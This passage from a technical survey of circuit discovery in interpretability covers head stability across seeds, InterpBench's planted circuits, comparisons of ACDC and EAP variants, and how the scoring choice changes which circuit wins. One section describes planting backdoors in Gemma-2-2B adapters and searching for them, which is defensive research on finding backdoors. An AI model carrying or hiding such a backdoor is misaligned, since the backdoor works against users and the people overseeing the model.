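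Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, repeatedly trained 26 transformer designs from new random starting weights, 50 times for each design with up to eight layers and five times for each with twelve. They matched every attention head in one network with the head in the same layer of each of the other networks that distributed its attention most similarly. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity between matched heads was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. A training method that keeps weights small made heads more consistent in the deeper designs and barely changed how well the networks predicted text.

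This measure also has a selection error, because it always uses the best match. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, the similarities rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger number of candidates. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble one another more within a single network, so a close match is easier to find there.

If a head in one network has no counterpart in another, a circuit that contains it can still be correct for the first network, but it can't support a claim about transformers in general.

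### Networks with a planted circuit

Researchers can check a search directly if they already know the answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, created 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, they started with a program that turns a simple algorithm into a working transformer. Most of the weights in such a transformer are zero, which makes it unlike a normally trained one. They therefore trained a new network to reproduce its circuit:

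1. Assign each part of the known circuit to a part of the new network.
2. Replace the activations of matching parts with those from another input, and train the new network to give the same output as the original.
3. Replace the activations of parts outside the circuit, and train the network to keep its output unchanged.

The third step matters because without it, parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

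Gupta and colleagues tested how well five methods ranked the circuit's edges above the other edges in 16 of the networks. ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and both versions of Subnetwork Probing. They found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, which doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

Planting the circuits may have affected these results. The trained networks had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they matched the circuits perfectly. The small gradients could explain why plain EAP did badly, and the problem might not arise in ordinary networks. The networks are also tiny and perform one task each. Even the "known" circuits depend on the choice of ablation. Replacing the activations of parts outside them with averages had no effect, but setting the activations to zero did for some parts.

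Masiak and colleagues planted circuits in a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B. They attached 63 adapters with 64 units each, then trained only the first few units in each adapter on backdoor examples and all the units on ordinary examples. They then searched for the backdoor without using any information about which units the backdoor examples had trained. Each row of the table gives medians over three networks, except the fourth row, which covers two because the third network failed verification.

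| Planted units per adapter | Planted units in total | Circuit size | Share of the circuit that was planted | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |
| None | – | 200 | 11% | 12.5% |

The last row is a control that gives the overlap between the circuits and the first eight units of each adapter when the backdoor could be anywhere. This overlap was close to chance, so the search had no built-in bias toward those units.

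When only one or two units per adapter were planted, most of the units in the circuit the search found were not planted ones. Yet all eleven networks also had a circuit made entirely of planted units that passed both tests. The search therefore included unnecessary units, but we can't simply call its circuits wrong, because they passed the same tests.

Masiak and colleagues knew only which region contained the backdoor, not which units in that region formed the circuit. Keeping the whole region and ablating everything else reproduced the backdoor in only two of the eleven networks, because some planted units suppressed it once the units outside the region were ablated. The method also needs matched prompts with and without the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

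When a search misses a planted circuit, comparing the planted circuit's score with the returned circuit's score can show why. If the planted circuit scores higher, the search failed to find a higher-scoring circuit. If it scores lower, a better search wouldn't help, because the scoring method ranks a wrong circuit above the planted one.

### When the score changes the winner

*CircuitKIT* shows how the choice of score can decide which circuit ranks highest. It compares circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using 256 prompts to find them and 256 to evaluate them. EAP-GP is another variant of EAP. The last column gives the share of the published circuit's heads that each method found.

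| Method | Recovery under patching | Faithfulness with the rest set to zero | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% |

The first three methods all get a perfect score under patching. EAP scores highest by a wide margin under zero ablation. EAP-GP matches the published heads best, although its zero-ablation score is by far the lowest of the three. The comparison used only one random seed, but a gap as large as 0.883 to 0.217 is unlikely to be due to chance. A search that provably maximised recovery under patching could return any of these three circuits.

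The published circuit's score also depends on the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that replacing activations outside the circuit with ones from prompts with three unrelated names made it less faithful than replacing them with averages. The paper suggests that the original researchers might have included different edges if they had used another test.

A circuit's score also depends on which edges the test keeps. If a circuit contains one edge from a head, some tests keep all of that head's outgoing edges, while others keep only the selected one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping all of them raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

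A search method's settings can also change which circuit it finds. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG twice on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. One run summed each edge's estimates over the prompts and replaced activations with their averages. The other took the median estimate and replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but they shared only three edges.

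The ranking of search methods can reverse from one study to another. ACDC came last in the *CircuitKIT* comparison but was among the best on InterpBench. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the accuracy of the Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by choosing the score before they search, based on what they want to know. Faithfulness suits a search for components that could produce a behaviour alone, while the drop when components are removed suits a search for those whose ablation would stop it. If researchers try several scores and report only the one with the most impressive result, they make another selection error. Testing on new prompts won't correct it, because the chosen score may favour the same circuit on any prompts.
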